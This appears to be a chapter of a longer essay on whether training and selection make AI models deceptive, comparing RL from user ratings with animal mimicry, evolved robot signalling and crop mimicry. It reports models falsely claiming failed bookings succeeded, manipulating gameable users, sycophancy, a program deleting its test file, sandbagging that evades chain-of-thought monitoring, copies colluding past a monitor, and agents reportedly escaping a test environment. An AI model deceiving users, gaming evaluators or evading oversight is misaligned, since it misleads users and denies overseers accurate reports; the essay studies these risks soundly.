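Micah Carroll, one of the critics, had earlier found deception in his own experiments. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by a second language model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through safety training and almost always behaved well at the start.

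In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to book a trip, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, and within a few rounds of training it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. This is almost identical to the running example, where admitting failure has a low approval rate and bluffing has a higher one.

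In another scenario, users told the assistant about a harmful wish, such as a temptation to take drugs. Williams and colleagues made some of these users "gameable", meaning that the users rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them and to give the rest appropriate advice. It could use background information about users' character to tell the two groups apart, and the effect persisted in versions that did not describe anyone as gullible.

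A 2% error rate offers little protection if the model can recognise the cases in which its evaluator errs. Suppose encouragement raises approval by 0.5 among the 2% of users who are gameable and lowers it by 0.5 among everyone else. A model that encouraged everybody would lose 0.48 on average. A model that encouraged only the gameable users would gain 0.01 on average, with no loss to offset it. Williams and colleagues point out that models usually have no information about the paid raters who will judge them, so training on paid ratings can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

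When Williams and colleagues had the trained models write out their reasoning, they almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and sometimes proposed deceiving the user for that purpose. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this does not settle whether the deception was strategic, but the ratings were enough to reinforce it either way.

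The experiments had no real users, and Williams and colleagues chose scenarios in which they expected trouble. They also report that training over conversations of up to ten steps did not produce significantly more harm than training on one or two, apparently because the longer training was unstable.

A later experiment measured what the model itself seemed to believe. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied shopping assistants trained to maximise the user's immediate satisfaction. A user wants the cheapest product with a certain feature but can see only the prices. The assistant may know that the cheapest product has the feature, know that it lacks it, or have no information. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, this is how often the assistant claimed that the feature was there:

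| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

A model that had become confused about the products might give similar answers. To check this, Liang and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it gave to an answer as its belief. They computed a "Bullshit Index", equal to 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. The index is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly or invert them perfectly, as a consistent liar's would, and 1 when the two are uncorrelated. Training raised the index by about 0.29, and they conclude that the model still had much the same beliefs about the truth but had stopped reporting them.

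A probability read from a multiple-choice answer is only a rough measure of belief. The setup also nearly guarantees the first premise, since the reward was immediate satisfaction and the user could not check the claim. The experiment is better evidence of how thoroughly training exploits such blind spots than of how common they are. A company that collected ratings after the product arrived would reward the same claim much less.

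### Repairs that change the form of the deception

Williams and colleagues tried to fix their training by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before they entered the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming to have made bookings. The assistant instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, and the veto model often missed this.

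The filter had lowered the reward for one kind of deception but left honesty as unpopular as before. Suppose users approve 30% of false confirmations, 20% of attempts to change the subject and 10% of honest error reports. If the filter blocks false confirmations, changing the subject still gets twice the approval of honesty. Raising the approval of honest reports above 30% would put them ahead of both deceptions, and of any unforeseen evasion that scores no higher than those two. A designer who can identify honest reports may therefore get more from rewarding them than from banning deceptions one at a time.

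In the scenarios about harmful wishes and political opinions, the veto model recognised most of the bad behaviour, but the trained assistant still behaved badly. Williams and colleagues found that the assistant could learn this behaviour from borderline conversations that got past the filter. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data also helped little with harmful wishes, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the fix had worked.

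Stricter fact-checking could have a similar effect. Liang and colleagues measured paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, as when a seller mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its risks. An evaluator that only checks whether each sentence is true would approve paltering. In the shopping experiment, paltering became more common after training, and its estimated harm to the buyer rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the harm from unsupported claims stayed about the same.

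Each repair to an evaluator still removes some deceptions, and those that remain may be rarer at the start, harder to carry out or less rewarding. But a developer has to measure deception again after each repair, because the earlier measurement covers only the earlier form of deception.

### What happens if nobody repairs the evaluator

Harris mathematically models an evaluator whose weakness never changes. In his model, AI systems design their successors, and a system's fitness is the computing power that people give to those successors. He assumes that fitness is the sum of contributions from real capability and from deceiving the people who judge. A successor's capability depends only on its parent's capability, and its deception only on its parent's deception.

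Harris also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which then only copies itself. Locked copies preserve any success that appears. He proves that under these conditions the population's average fitness approaches the highest value its members can reach.

Suppose capability can add up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 2. Because the two vary independently, some system can eventually come close to both limits, so average fitness approaches 12. If deception's average contribution stayed at 1, average fitness could never exceed 11. The average contributions of both must therefore approach their maximums, even though deception adds much less than capability.

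In the running example, a more capable model gains less from bluffing, so it is false to assume that capability and deception make additive contributions to fitness. Harris's conclusion doesn't really need that assumption, though. If more of either always raises fitness, whatever the level of the other, fitness is still highest when both are at their maximum. The conclusion would fail if blatant deception lowered the score, because selection would then favour a moderate amount. It would also fail if models solved every task, since they would have nothing left to bluff about, but that may never happen because developers tend to give better models harder tasks.

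How much deception survives selection depends on the shape of its trade-off with capability. Suppose capability *c* and deception *d* draw on the same limited resources, so that *c*² + *d*² cannot exceed 1. If they contribute equally to fitness, selection settles at about 0.71 for each. If a unit of deception contributes half as much as a unit of capability, selection settles at about 0.89 for capability and 0.45 for deception. If instead each unit of deception displaces a full unit of capability, so that *c* + *d* cannot exceed 1, deception disappears whenever it contributes less per unit than capability.

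For language models, the link may well be reversed, with greater capability making more deception possible. The skill of explaining things clearly can also make a false explanation convincing, and a model that understands its task better can better judge which shortcuts a rater will miss. If so, Harris's conclusion would hold more strongly.

His result concerns the distant future and includes no timetable. It also leaves out people's responses to what the systems do. That is reasonable in a first model, but it rules out someone noticing the deception and changing the criteria.

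### Whether objective criteria help

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. He expects that systems would still reward hack by exploiting flaws in the criteria, but that selection would no longer favour deceiving human evaluators in particular.

This seems right as a claim about selection. If no human belief affects the score, a behaviour cannot spread by giving a human a false belief. In the running example, bluffs and admissions both earn nothing when only the tests count, so neither has an advantage. But removing the pressure to deceive does not create pressure to be honest, and the model may keep any habit of bluffing it learned in pretraining.

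People can also be deceived as a side effect. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, a program earned the training reward by passing two automatic tests, with no human judgement involved. The resulting programs still fooled people more often, because the human evaluators checked programs in much the same way as the tests did and missed the same kinds of errors. Strictly speaking, this was reward hacking, since the programs were rewarded for passing the tests and not for convincing anyone, but the distinction would matter little to someone who installed a faulty program.

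When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs only for passing every test, an average of 34 per problem, the evaluators' confidence became better calibrated. If that comparison holds up against the criticism of their code, it suggests that how much a test covers matters more than whether a person is involved. Automatic evaluators can also be deceived. Charles Ofria's digital organisms, for example, stopped replicating whenever they recognised his test inputs.

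Developers also lack objective criteria for much of what people want from language models. They can test whether code runs, but career advice or a summary of a dispute usually needs a judge. If they train on testable tasks and use human ratings for everything else, the rated tasks still create pressure to deceive raters.

### Better tests in a simulated population

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) compares fixed and changing evaluators. Each model in the simulation holds a set of "beliefs". Each belief has a true value, which is good or bad for the world, and an alignment signal, which determines how good it looks on a test. A belief counts as deceptive if its value is negative but its signal is positive. Models with higher test scores leave more copies in the next generation.

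The evaluator's skill is the correlation ρ between value and signal. If both follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

This share is 25% when the test is unrelated to value, about 10% when ρ is 0.8, and zero when the test is perfect. After selection by a fixed test, the average share was 35% for the useless test and still zero for the perfect one. Selecting more aggressively on test scores sped up the process but barely changed where it ended, which depended much more on the quality of the test.

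Eicher then drew beliefs from a good, a roughly neutral and a deceptive cluster. Even when only 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. This isn't a threefold increase, because many beliefs from the neutral cluster will also have had a slightly negative value and a positive signal, and so counted as deceptive from the start.

In the last set of simulations, the evaluator could change. When ρ rose steadily, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 4.4 percentage points lower than with a fixed evaluator. Test scores fell by 0.10, and the gain in true value narrowly missed statistical significance. Adaptive tests, which added questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs, did not help by themselves. True value fell by 0.06, possibly because the changing questions disrupted the population before it could adjust.

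The best result came from combining a more skilled evaluator, adaptive tests and mutation, which replaced some inherited beliefs with random new ones. The share of deceptive beliefs fell by 8.7 points, true value rose by 0.12, and test scores stayed about the same. Mutation may help because even a better test can only select from the beliefs already present. Similarly, repairing the evaluator can do little for a language model that no longer produces honest admissions in training.

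Eicher concludes that no single measure is enough, partly because he counts the lower test scores under a better evaluator as a loss, but they may not be one. In the running example, making the evaluator stricter about bluffs cuts the bluffing model's approvals from 66 to 58. The model solves as many tasks as before and loses only approvals it had gained by bluffing. A developer who competes on published scores might still be reluctant to lose them, which could delay a repair.

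Eicher did not test the two evaluator changes together without mutation, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. The beliefs in his simulation are pairs of random numbers, and nothing in it learns to anticipate the test. The simulation is useful mainly as a warning that an apparent improvement, such as targeting known deceptions, can fail when the underlying judgement stays just as poor.

### Noticing the fault in time

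A developer can only repair a fault that someone has noticed. In the running example, a model that always bluffs produces 40 bluffs per 100 tasks, and the evaluator rejects 28 of them. Anyone who read the rejected attempts would see the bluffing, even though the overall approval rate had gone up. If training then finds bluffs that earn 90% approval, the overall approval rate reaches 90% and the evaluator rejects only four bluffs, leaving less evidence of a worse problem.

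The timing makes this harder. Under the plain policy gradient, with a constant advantage of 0.08, bluffing takes 593 time units to rise from 1% of failures to 10%, but only another 166 to reach 90%. A developer who measured it every 200 units could find it below 10% at one check and above 90% at the next. Between those checks, training would update the model many times while the evaluator stayed the same.

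Developers can check earlier. If a model bluffs on 1% of its failures, a random sample of 300 failures has a 95% chance of including at least one bluff. But inspectors must be able to recognise a bluff, so they need more time or information than the training evaluator had. Wen and colleagues note that developers who spot-check a few answers can be misled in the same way as paid raters. Some researchers hope to avoid this problem by examining a model's internals instead of its answers.

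OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update shows how quickly a company can act once it sees the problem. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later because the new version flattered users and endorsed whatever they said. OpenAI later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

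Before the release, automated evaluations and a small user trial both looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same user approval that had caused the fault. About five months earlier, Williams and colleagues had described the danger of training on user ratings.

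Going back to the previous version took days, far less time than any animal population would need to lose a deceptive trait, which counts against the fourth premise. But the flattery was easy to notice, and many people were using the model. If the update had taught the model to hide failures that users rarely discover, the ratings might have stayed high and nobody might have complained.

A company might notice deception before release and shelve the model. That would keep it from the public but leave the training evaluator unchanged. Unless the company found out what had rewarded the deception, a successor trained the same way could also learn to deceive.

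## Reproduction, rivals and the costs that keep signals honest

A company must notice that its evaluator is rewarding deception before it can fix the problem, but animals have a protection that works without anyone noticing. If a signal misleads receivers often enough, those that respond to it do worse than those that ignore it, and the response fades through learning or natural selection until deceivers no longer benefit. This is one reason the fourth premise of the inference, that nothing removes deceivers fast enough, often fails in nature. Training usually lacks this protection, although it also lacks some of the pressures that lead animals to deceive.

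### Why many animal signals are honest

An animal gains nothing by misleading a receiver if it shares in that receiver's success. A honeybee's dance directs her nestmates to flowers, and if she sent them the wrong way, the colony would raise fewer of her sisters.

When interests conflict, a signal can still be honest if the cost of faking it exceeds the benefit. Roaring tires a red deer stag, and a stag in poor condition cannot roar as fast as a strong one. Suppose that scaring off a rival has a benefit of 5, and that roaring fast enough to do so has a cost of 2 for a strong stag and 7 for a weak one. The strong stag gains 3 by roaring and the weak one would lose 2, so only strong stags roar at that rate. The signal is reliable because a weak stag would lose by faking it, and it would be just as reliable if roaring had no cost for strong stags.

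A language model can claim success as easily as it can admit failure, and training ignores effort anyway unless it affects the score. A developer can still make bluffing harder by demanding evidence that is easy to supply after real success, such as the log of a passing test. If the evaluator in the running example rejects every bluff without a convincing log, and a model that has failed can forge one only one time in five, approval of bluffs drops from 30% to 6%, below the 10% for honest admissions. But training would reinforce every forgery that worked, and once forgeries succeed more than one time in three, bluffs are again approved more often than honest admissions.

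### How many mimics a warning can protect

Even if faking a signal doesn't reduce the signaler's fitness, receivers can limit deception by no longer responding. The standard example is mimicry. Many toxic insects have bright patterns that predators learn to avoid, and some harmless insects have evolved the same patterns.

Suppose a predator gains 1 from eating a harmless insect, loses 4 from eating a toxic one, and gets nothing if it leaves both alone. If a share *t* of the insects with the pattern are toxic, an attack brings on average

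(1 − *t*) − 4*t* = 1 − 5*t*

Suppose a predator gains 1 point from eating a mimic and loses 4 from eating a toxic insect. It does better to avoid their shared pattern as long as more than 20% of the insects bearing it are toxic. With 30 toxic insects and 70 mimics, a predator that ate them all would gain 70 points and lose 120. With 10 toxic insects and 90 mimics, it would gain 90 and lose 40, so the pattern would no longer protect any of them.

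The limit depends on how much a toxic insect harms the predator and on what other food is available. If the harm were only 1, mimics would lose their protection at 50%, and if it were 19, they would keep it up to 95%. A predator that could gain 0.5 from other food in the time an attack takes should avoid the pattern until mimics reach 90%.

Searcy and Nowicki's finding that animal signals are reliable on average therefore leaves room for a great deal of deception. Receivers stop mimics from taking over completely, but in this example predators still do better by heeding the pattern when nearly four warnings in five are false.

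People who rely on a language model should tolerate fewer false signals, because believing a false one hurts them more than ignoring a true one. Suppose a user gains 1 by using finished work and loses 4 by using unfinished work. The user should stop trusting the model once more than 20% of its claims of success are false. In the running example, where 40 claims in 100 are bluffs, a user who trusted every claim would gain 60 and lose 160. If the model solved 90 tasks and bluffed on 10, the user would gain 90 and lose 40, so a sensible user would keep trusting it despite being deceived one time in ten.

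A mimic loses its advantage once mimics become too common, but a fixed reward model does not become harder to fool as bluffing spreads. Its errors have no consequences for it, and its parameters stay the same while it scores another model's attempts. If it approves 30% of bluffs when bluffing is rare, it still approves 30% when the model being trained does nothing else. Users may well become sceptical, but their scepticism affects training only if someone records it and changes the evaluator. On this point, the fourth premise is more secure in training than in nature.

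### Robots that evolved to mislead one another

Biologists can seldom vary the conditions under which animals evolve signals. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) did so with simulated robots in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*. They evolved 100 colonies of 10 robots for 500 generations. A robot earned points for time spent beside a food source and lost points beside a poison source. Both sources glowed red, and robots could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could also emit blue light, visible to the others, without losing points for doing so. But revealing the food could reduce a robot's own feeding time, since only eight robots could feed at once and they sometimes pushed one another away.

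The experiment varied which robots lived together and which reproduced. A colony contained either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The parents of the next generation were either the 200 best individuals or all the robots in the 20 best colonies. Floreano and colleagues ran each of the four combinations 20 times, starting from random behaviour, and compared the results with colonies that had no blue light.

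In three of the combinations, robots evolved useful signals and found more food than robots without lights. When clones lived together and whole colonies competed, robots in 12 of the 20 runs lit up near the food and attracted the others. In the remaining 8 they lit up near the poison, and in 7 of those the others avoided blue light.

Misleading signals evolved only among unrelated robots selected as individuals. These robots tended to emit blue light when far from the food, yet in 17 of 20 runs other robots still approached blue light. Colonies of these robots did worse than colonies without lights.

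Floreano and colleagues suggest that the deception relied on a response that had evolved because blue light was informative. In the early generations robots shone at random, and since they gathered around the food, more blue light came from there. On their account, robots therefore evolved to follow blue light, and shining elsewhere then drew competitors away from the food. The attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, as we would expect if receivers were beginning to stop responding.

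Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed that process more closely. They again selected the best individuals from 100 groups of 10 unrelated robots, over 500 generations in each of 20 runs. When they forced robots to shine at random, their attraction to blue light kept growing. When the robots could evolve their own use of the light, the information it gave about food peaked at generation 16 and then fell steeply, because robots that shone near the food attracted other robots and did worse.

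Blue light never stopped carrying some information about food. As it became less informative, robots responded to it less, so a robot lost less by shining near food, and selection against shining there weakened. By the end, 61.5% of robots never shone near food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time. This is a weaker case of deception than the first, because hiding food leaves others ignorant but need not give them a false belief. It still shows that receivers that adapt can remove the pressure to mislead them without anyone punishing the deceiver. If the robots had kept responding as strongly as before, as a fixed reward model would, the pressure would have continued.

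Relatedness favoured honesty in the robot experiments because the clones were both senders and receivers, so a misleading signal hurt the sender's own genes. A model's rollouts are also like clones, since they all come from the same parameters, but in training the model sends its signals to a rater. It shares the rater's interest only to the extent that the score depends on the rater being right. Two copies trained on a shared reward might signal honestly to each other and still mislead a third party. Something like this happened in the loan experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, where one copy's critical wording guided the other copy's decisions and passed the monitor.

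### Whether AI systems evolve like wildlife or livestock

Individual selection and competition for food produced deception in the robots. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems are heading for similar conditions. His argument concerns the whole population of AI systems and their successors, not the training of one model. He argues that natural selection acts on anything that varies and competes, and that it usually favours selfish species over those that are altruistic to others. AI agents that pursue their own interests may therefore be better at persisting. He expects companies and governments to adopt the agents that are most effective against their rivals, and expects these agents to be deceptive and to seek power.

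In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development could meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, which are variation, differences in fitness, and inheritance. They deny that Hendrycks's conclusion follows, since dog breeding meets the same conditions. Breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or kept those dogs from reproducing, so competition to reproduce made dogs docile.

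To explain the difference, Boudry and Friederich draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats natural selection as a matter of degree. He places each population in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions include how faithfully individuals copy themselves and how smoothly fitness changes as traits change. AI development is far from the typical cases of natural selection. Companies borrow methods from one another, which mixes the lines of descent, and a new model may differ from the last by a large designed change instead of many small mutations. Most importantly for their argument, people with foresight decide which systems to keep. They call this domestication and warn that it does not guarantee safety, because people have also bred dogs to fight.

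They also consider an AI that understands what people select for and hides its selfish aims. They answer that such an AI must already be selfish, so the case cannot explain where selfishness comes from. They argue that natural selection could produce it only if each generation became slightly more selfish without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and say they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

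*Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, appeared in PNAS in April 2026. Its abstract separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. According to the abstract, cheating, parasitism and deception reliably appear where programs copy themselves without supervision, even in very simple systems. One of the paper's examples is Tierra, a digital environment in which small programs compete for memory and processing time.

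Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, that the kind of control breeders have lowers the risk, but they doubt that it will last. Boudry quotes their objections at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Farmers breed animals for traits such as milk and fur, which do not affect who is in control, whereas developers breed AI for intelligence, which might. The developer is also only the first to select. A company may select for docility, and a platform may then select for engagement or for getting past filters.

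Boudry replies that chess programs became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. He argues that many selectors with different tastes are still breeders, like the thousands of farmers who shaped medieval crops. If a platform selects for addictive chatbots, the harm comes from people seeking profit, not from blind evolution.

The second of these replies does not help much against functional deception. A model that flatters users because a platform rewards engagement deceives them equally well whether the cause is greed or blind selection. The domestication argument is about selfishness and the drive to dominate, and it is strong on those points because training a single model does not require it to survive, find resources or defeat competitors. The five premises mention none of these requirements.

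The debate continued in July 2026, when PNAS published a letter from Boudry and a reply. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective action against serious threats. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argued that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

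In *What Does AI Want?*, his response that month, Boudry argues that a deceiver in biology has something at stake. A moth need not understand the false eyes on its wings, but the genes for them become more or less common depending on whether the eyes work. He argues that a deployed language model has no such stake, because whether it fools anyone has no effect on its future, and that what looks like deception is imitation of deceptive people. He quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning operates on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems that have to survive.

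This is correct for a model whose parameters no longer change. During training, however, each approved bluff makes bluffing more probable. Drexler's own list begins with parameters, and functional deception needs only selection on parameters. Deployment can also feed back into training, as it did when OpenAI used ratings from ChatGPT users to update GPT-4o. Boudry has a good reason to deny that current models deceive to preserve themselves, but that reason does not rule out training that reinforces false impressions.

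One reader objected in a comment on the essay that OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. The attack shows that control over AI systems can fail. But escaped agents would form an ecosystem in the biological sense only if they also copied themselves, passed on their differences to their copies, and kept doing so long enough for the better copiers to become more common.

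### Weeds that came to look like crops

Selective breeding is in some ways a better analogy for training than natural selection. A developer chooses what to reward, as a breeder chooses which animals to mate, and both can produce behaviour opposite to what competition alone would produce.

Breeders can select only for traits they can observe, and this weakness carries over to AI. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "man can act only on external and visible characters". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar point about AI in their reply, arguing that people will be able to judge complex systems only by outward behaviour. Boudry answers that breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. They did, but they were selecting for traits they could see, such as size and tameness. Weeds are a better test because the trait people wanted to remove could be hidden.

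Farmers have long weeded rice fields by hand while the plants are young. Barnyard grass usually sprawls and often has reddish stems, so it is easy to spot. Plants that happened to be upright and green escaped more often and left more seed. Some populations now look so much like young rice that even experienced farmers have trouble telling the two apart before they flower. Biologists call this Vavilovian mimicry, after the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov.

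A small calculation shows how quickly weeding could do this. Suppose 1% of the weeds resemble rice, that weeding removes 90% of the obvious weeds but only 10% of the lookalikes, and that the survivors refill the field with offspring like themselves. Each season multiplies the ratio of lookalikes to obvious weeds by nine:

| Seasons of weeding | Lookalikes among the weeds | Weeds that the next weeding removes |
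|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 89% |
| 1 | 8% | 83% |
| 2 | 45% | 54% |
| 3 | 88% | 20% |

Real weeds take far longer, because resemblance builds up through many small changes and inheritance is imperfect. But weeding fails in this example because it has changed the weeds, while the farmers' standards and eyesight have stayed the same.

Crop mimicry answers Boudry and Friederich's doubt about gradual deception, which they thought would require designers who fail to respond at any stage. The rice farmers responded every season, and their response was the selection pressure for mimicry. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make the same argument about escaped AI, comparing imperfect containment to antibiotics that breed resistant bacteria. Crop mimicry extends the argument to cases where people are firmly in control.

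Boudry and Friederich could object, correctly, that weeds control their own reproduction and so were never domesticated. Crop mimicry is therefore only slightly informative about what happens to the traits a breeder wants, but it is informative about what people select by accident when they remove what they don't want. A bluff in training is closer to the weed than to the rice, because it appears among the rollouts without anyone intending it and persists if the evaluator fails to recognise it.

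Weeding still reduces bluffing. Suppose a model admits 95% of its failures, bluffs clumsily on 4% and skilfully on 1%. If training suppressed nine-tenths of the clumsy bluffs and one-tenth of the skilful ones, bluffing would fall from 5% to about 1.3%, though more than two-thirds of what remained would be skilful. The weeds in the rice field return because they seed themselves, whereas the return of bluffing depends on whether a skilful bluff scores higher than an honest admission.

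Imitation can also produce the qualities being imitated. Vavilov thought that rye began as a weed among wheat and barley and became a crop by coming to resemble them. A weed can look like rice as a seedling and still give the farmer nothing, but a plant that survives being harvested, threshed and sown with wheat needs large grains that stay on the stalk, which are useful to the farmer. Similarly, training that rewards the appearance of good work may produce good work if the evaluator's checks are hard to pass without doing the work.

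### Models trained to win an audience

Companies that sell AI systems do compete, and customers may select among models as well as products. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training models to win over an audience makes them less truthful. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three tasks: selling electronics from Amazon product descriptions, campaigning for candidates from their biographies, and writing social media posts about news articles. They prompted the models to be truthful.

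For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, each of whom chose one. In the simpler method, El and Zou trained the model to imitate the message that won the majority, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discarded the loser. Their other method, text feedback, also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both messages. They used 1,024 items per task for training and another 1,024 for testing.

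The trained models then competed against their untrained versions, and GPT-4o checked each message against its source for misrepresentation or disinformation. A gain of 6.3 points means the trained model won 56.3% of contests.

| Task and model | Gain, winners only | Gain, text feedback | Deceptive before training | Deceptive, winners only | Deceptive, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
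| Sales, Llama | 6.3 | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.4 | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.8 | 2.4 | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Deceptive content increased in five of the six rows. One trained model made up the detail that a watch had a silicone case, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. People also chose the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in sales was not specific to the simulated audience.

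The increases are smaller than they appear from the headline figures. The reported 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's change from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less deceptive. Under the simpler method, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by more than half, with almost no gain in sales.

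Deception also cannot explain most of the success. With text feedback, the share of Llama's sales pitches containing misrepresentation rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if each additional misleading pitch turned an even contest into a certain win, this would account for less than 0.2 points of the 5.9-point gain in win rate. For Qwen on social media, the same calculation gives 1.6 points out of 7.5. The models must have won mainly by other means, such as livelier writing, and some of the false details may have been by-products of that style.

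This makes the experiment better evidence for a side effect than for functional deception, which has to persist because it misleads. El and Zou could distinguish the two by checking whether pitches with false claims won more often than pitches for the same product without them.

### Whether deception needs rivals

The title of El and Zou's paper refers to an essay about destructive competition, but in their training one model wrote both of the competing messages. They did not run a version in which the audience rated one message at a time, so we cannot tell how much of the change came from competition and how much from training the model to please an audience.

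Deception does not require a rival, meaning another party that loses when the deceiver wins. The running example has no such party, and neither did the experiments by Williams and colleagues, whose booking assistant still learned to falsely claim success. Selection does always need alternatives, since a bluff becomes more common only by scoring higher than whatever else the model might have done.

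An example from evolutionary computing supports the same point, although its evaluator was an automatic test. *The artificial life lesson*, by adaptivesoftware, describes GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolving variants of it. One test compared a program's output with the correct output stored in a file. GenProg produced a variant that deleted the file, after which the test gave a perfect score to every program that ran. The deletion defeated the test, but it helped competing variants as much as the one that made it.

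Some deceptions depend on rivals. The robots gained by luring others away from the food only because there was not enough room around it, and the misleading signals disappeared when the robots shared genes or were selected as a colony. Training a model alone against a fixed evaluator does not reward deceptions of this kind. It also involves no arms race in which receivers improve and deceivers improve in response. The model's deceptions may therefore stay cruder than a cuckoo's egg, but they can become more common because no receiver is learning to resist them.

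Competition makes it harder for companies to resist the existing temptation to offer a model that bluffs. In the running example, an honest model that solves a share *s* of tasks has an approval rate of 0.1 + 0.8*s*, so it has to solve 70% of them to match the bluffing model's 66% approval. A company without competitors could accept 58% approval in exchange for honesty, but one whose customers choose by approval rates would lose them unless it made its model considerably more capable.

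Competition can also punish deception if customers find out about it. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety, regulators enforced standards and crashes were impossible to hide. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that AI companies are similarly competing to score better on tests of alignment, or how well a model's behaviour fits what people want. High scores are reassuring only if a model cannot get them by merely appearing honest. Misreported work is also harder to notice than a plane crash, and many users never discover it.

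If customers learn that some models bluff but cannot tell which, they may stop trusting all of them. Toxic insects suffer similarly when mimics become too numerous, because predators start attacking every insect with the warning pattern. An honest company would lose business because of its competitors' bluffs, and could win it back only with evidence that those competitors could not cheaply copy.

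## Access to the internals of a trained model

A company trying to show that its model is honest could look for evidence inside it. A predator sees only the signal, and an auditor sees a company's records and conduct, but a developer can read the text a model writes while it reasons and record its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A developer with access to the parameters can also alter those activations, or run the model again with one circumstance changed. If these methods find deception reliably, developers can remove it before it spreads, and the fourth premise fails.

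Functional deception is hard to find in this way because there may be no intention to detect. The booking assistant that learned from user ratings to report failed bookings as successful may not represent any wish to mislead. Its computations may still represent that the booking failed, which contradicts its reply, and it may stop making the false claim when users can see the error. Training records can also show whether good ratings sustained the false claim, whereas biologists usually have to infer the history of a signal.

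### Written reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If the assistant writes there that the tool failed and then tells the user that the booking went through, anyone who reads both texts can see the contradiction, whatever caused it. But a learned reflex may need no reasoning, and *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects more generally that monitoring the chain of thought misses any reasoning the model doesn't write out.

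Until recently, OpenAI's findings about written reasoning were encouraging. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is deceptive. It found that models that think for longer tend to be more monitorable, and that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not seem to reduce monitorability much. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring.

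GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, has less of that limitation. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the drop in monitorability "substantial". OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and its other evaluations suggest Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol.

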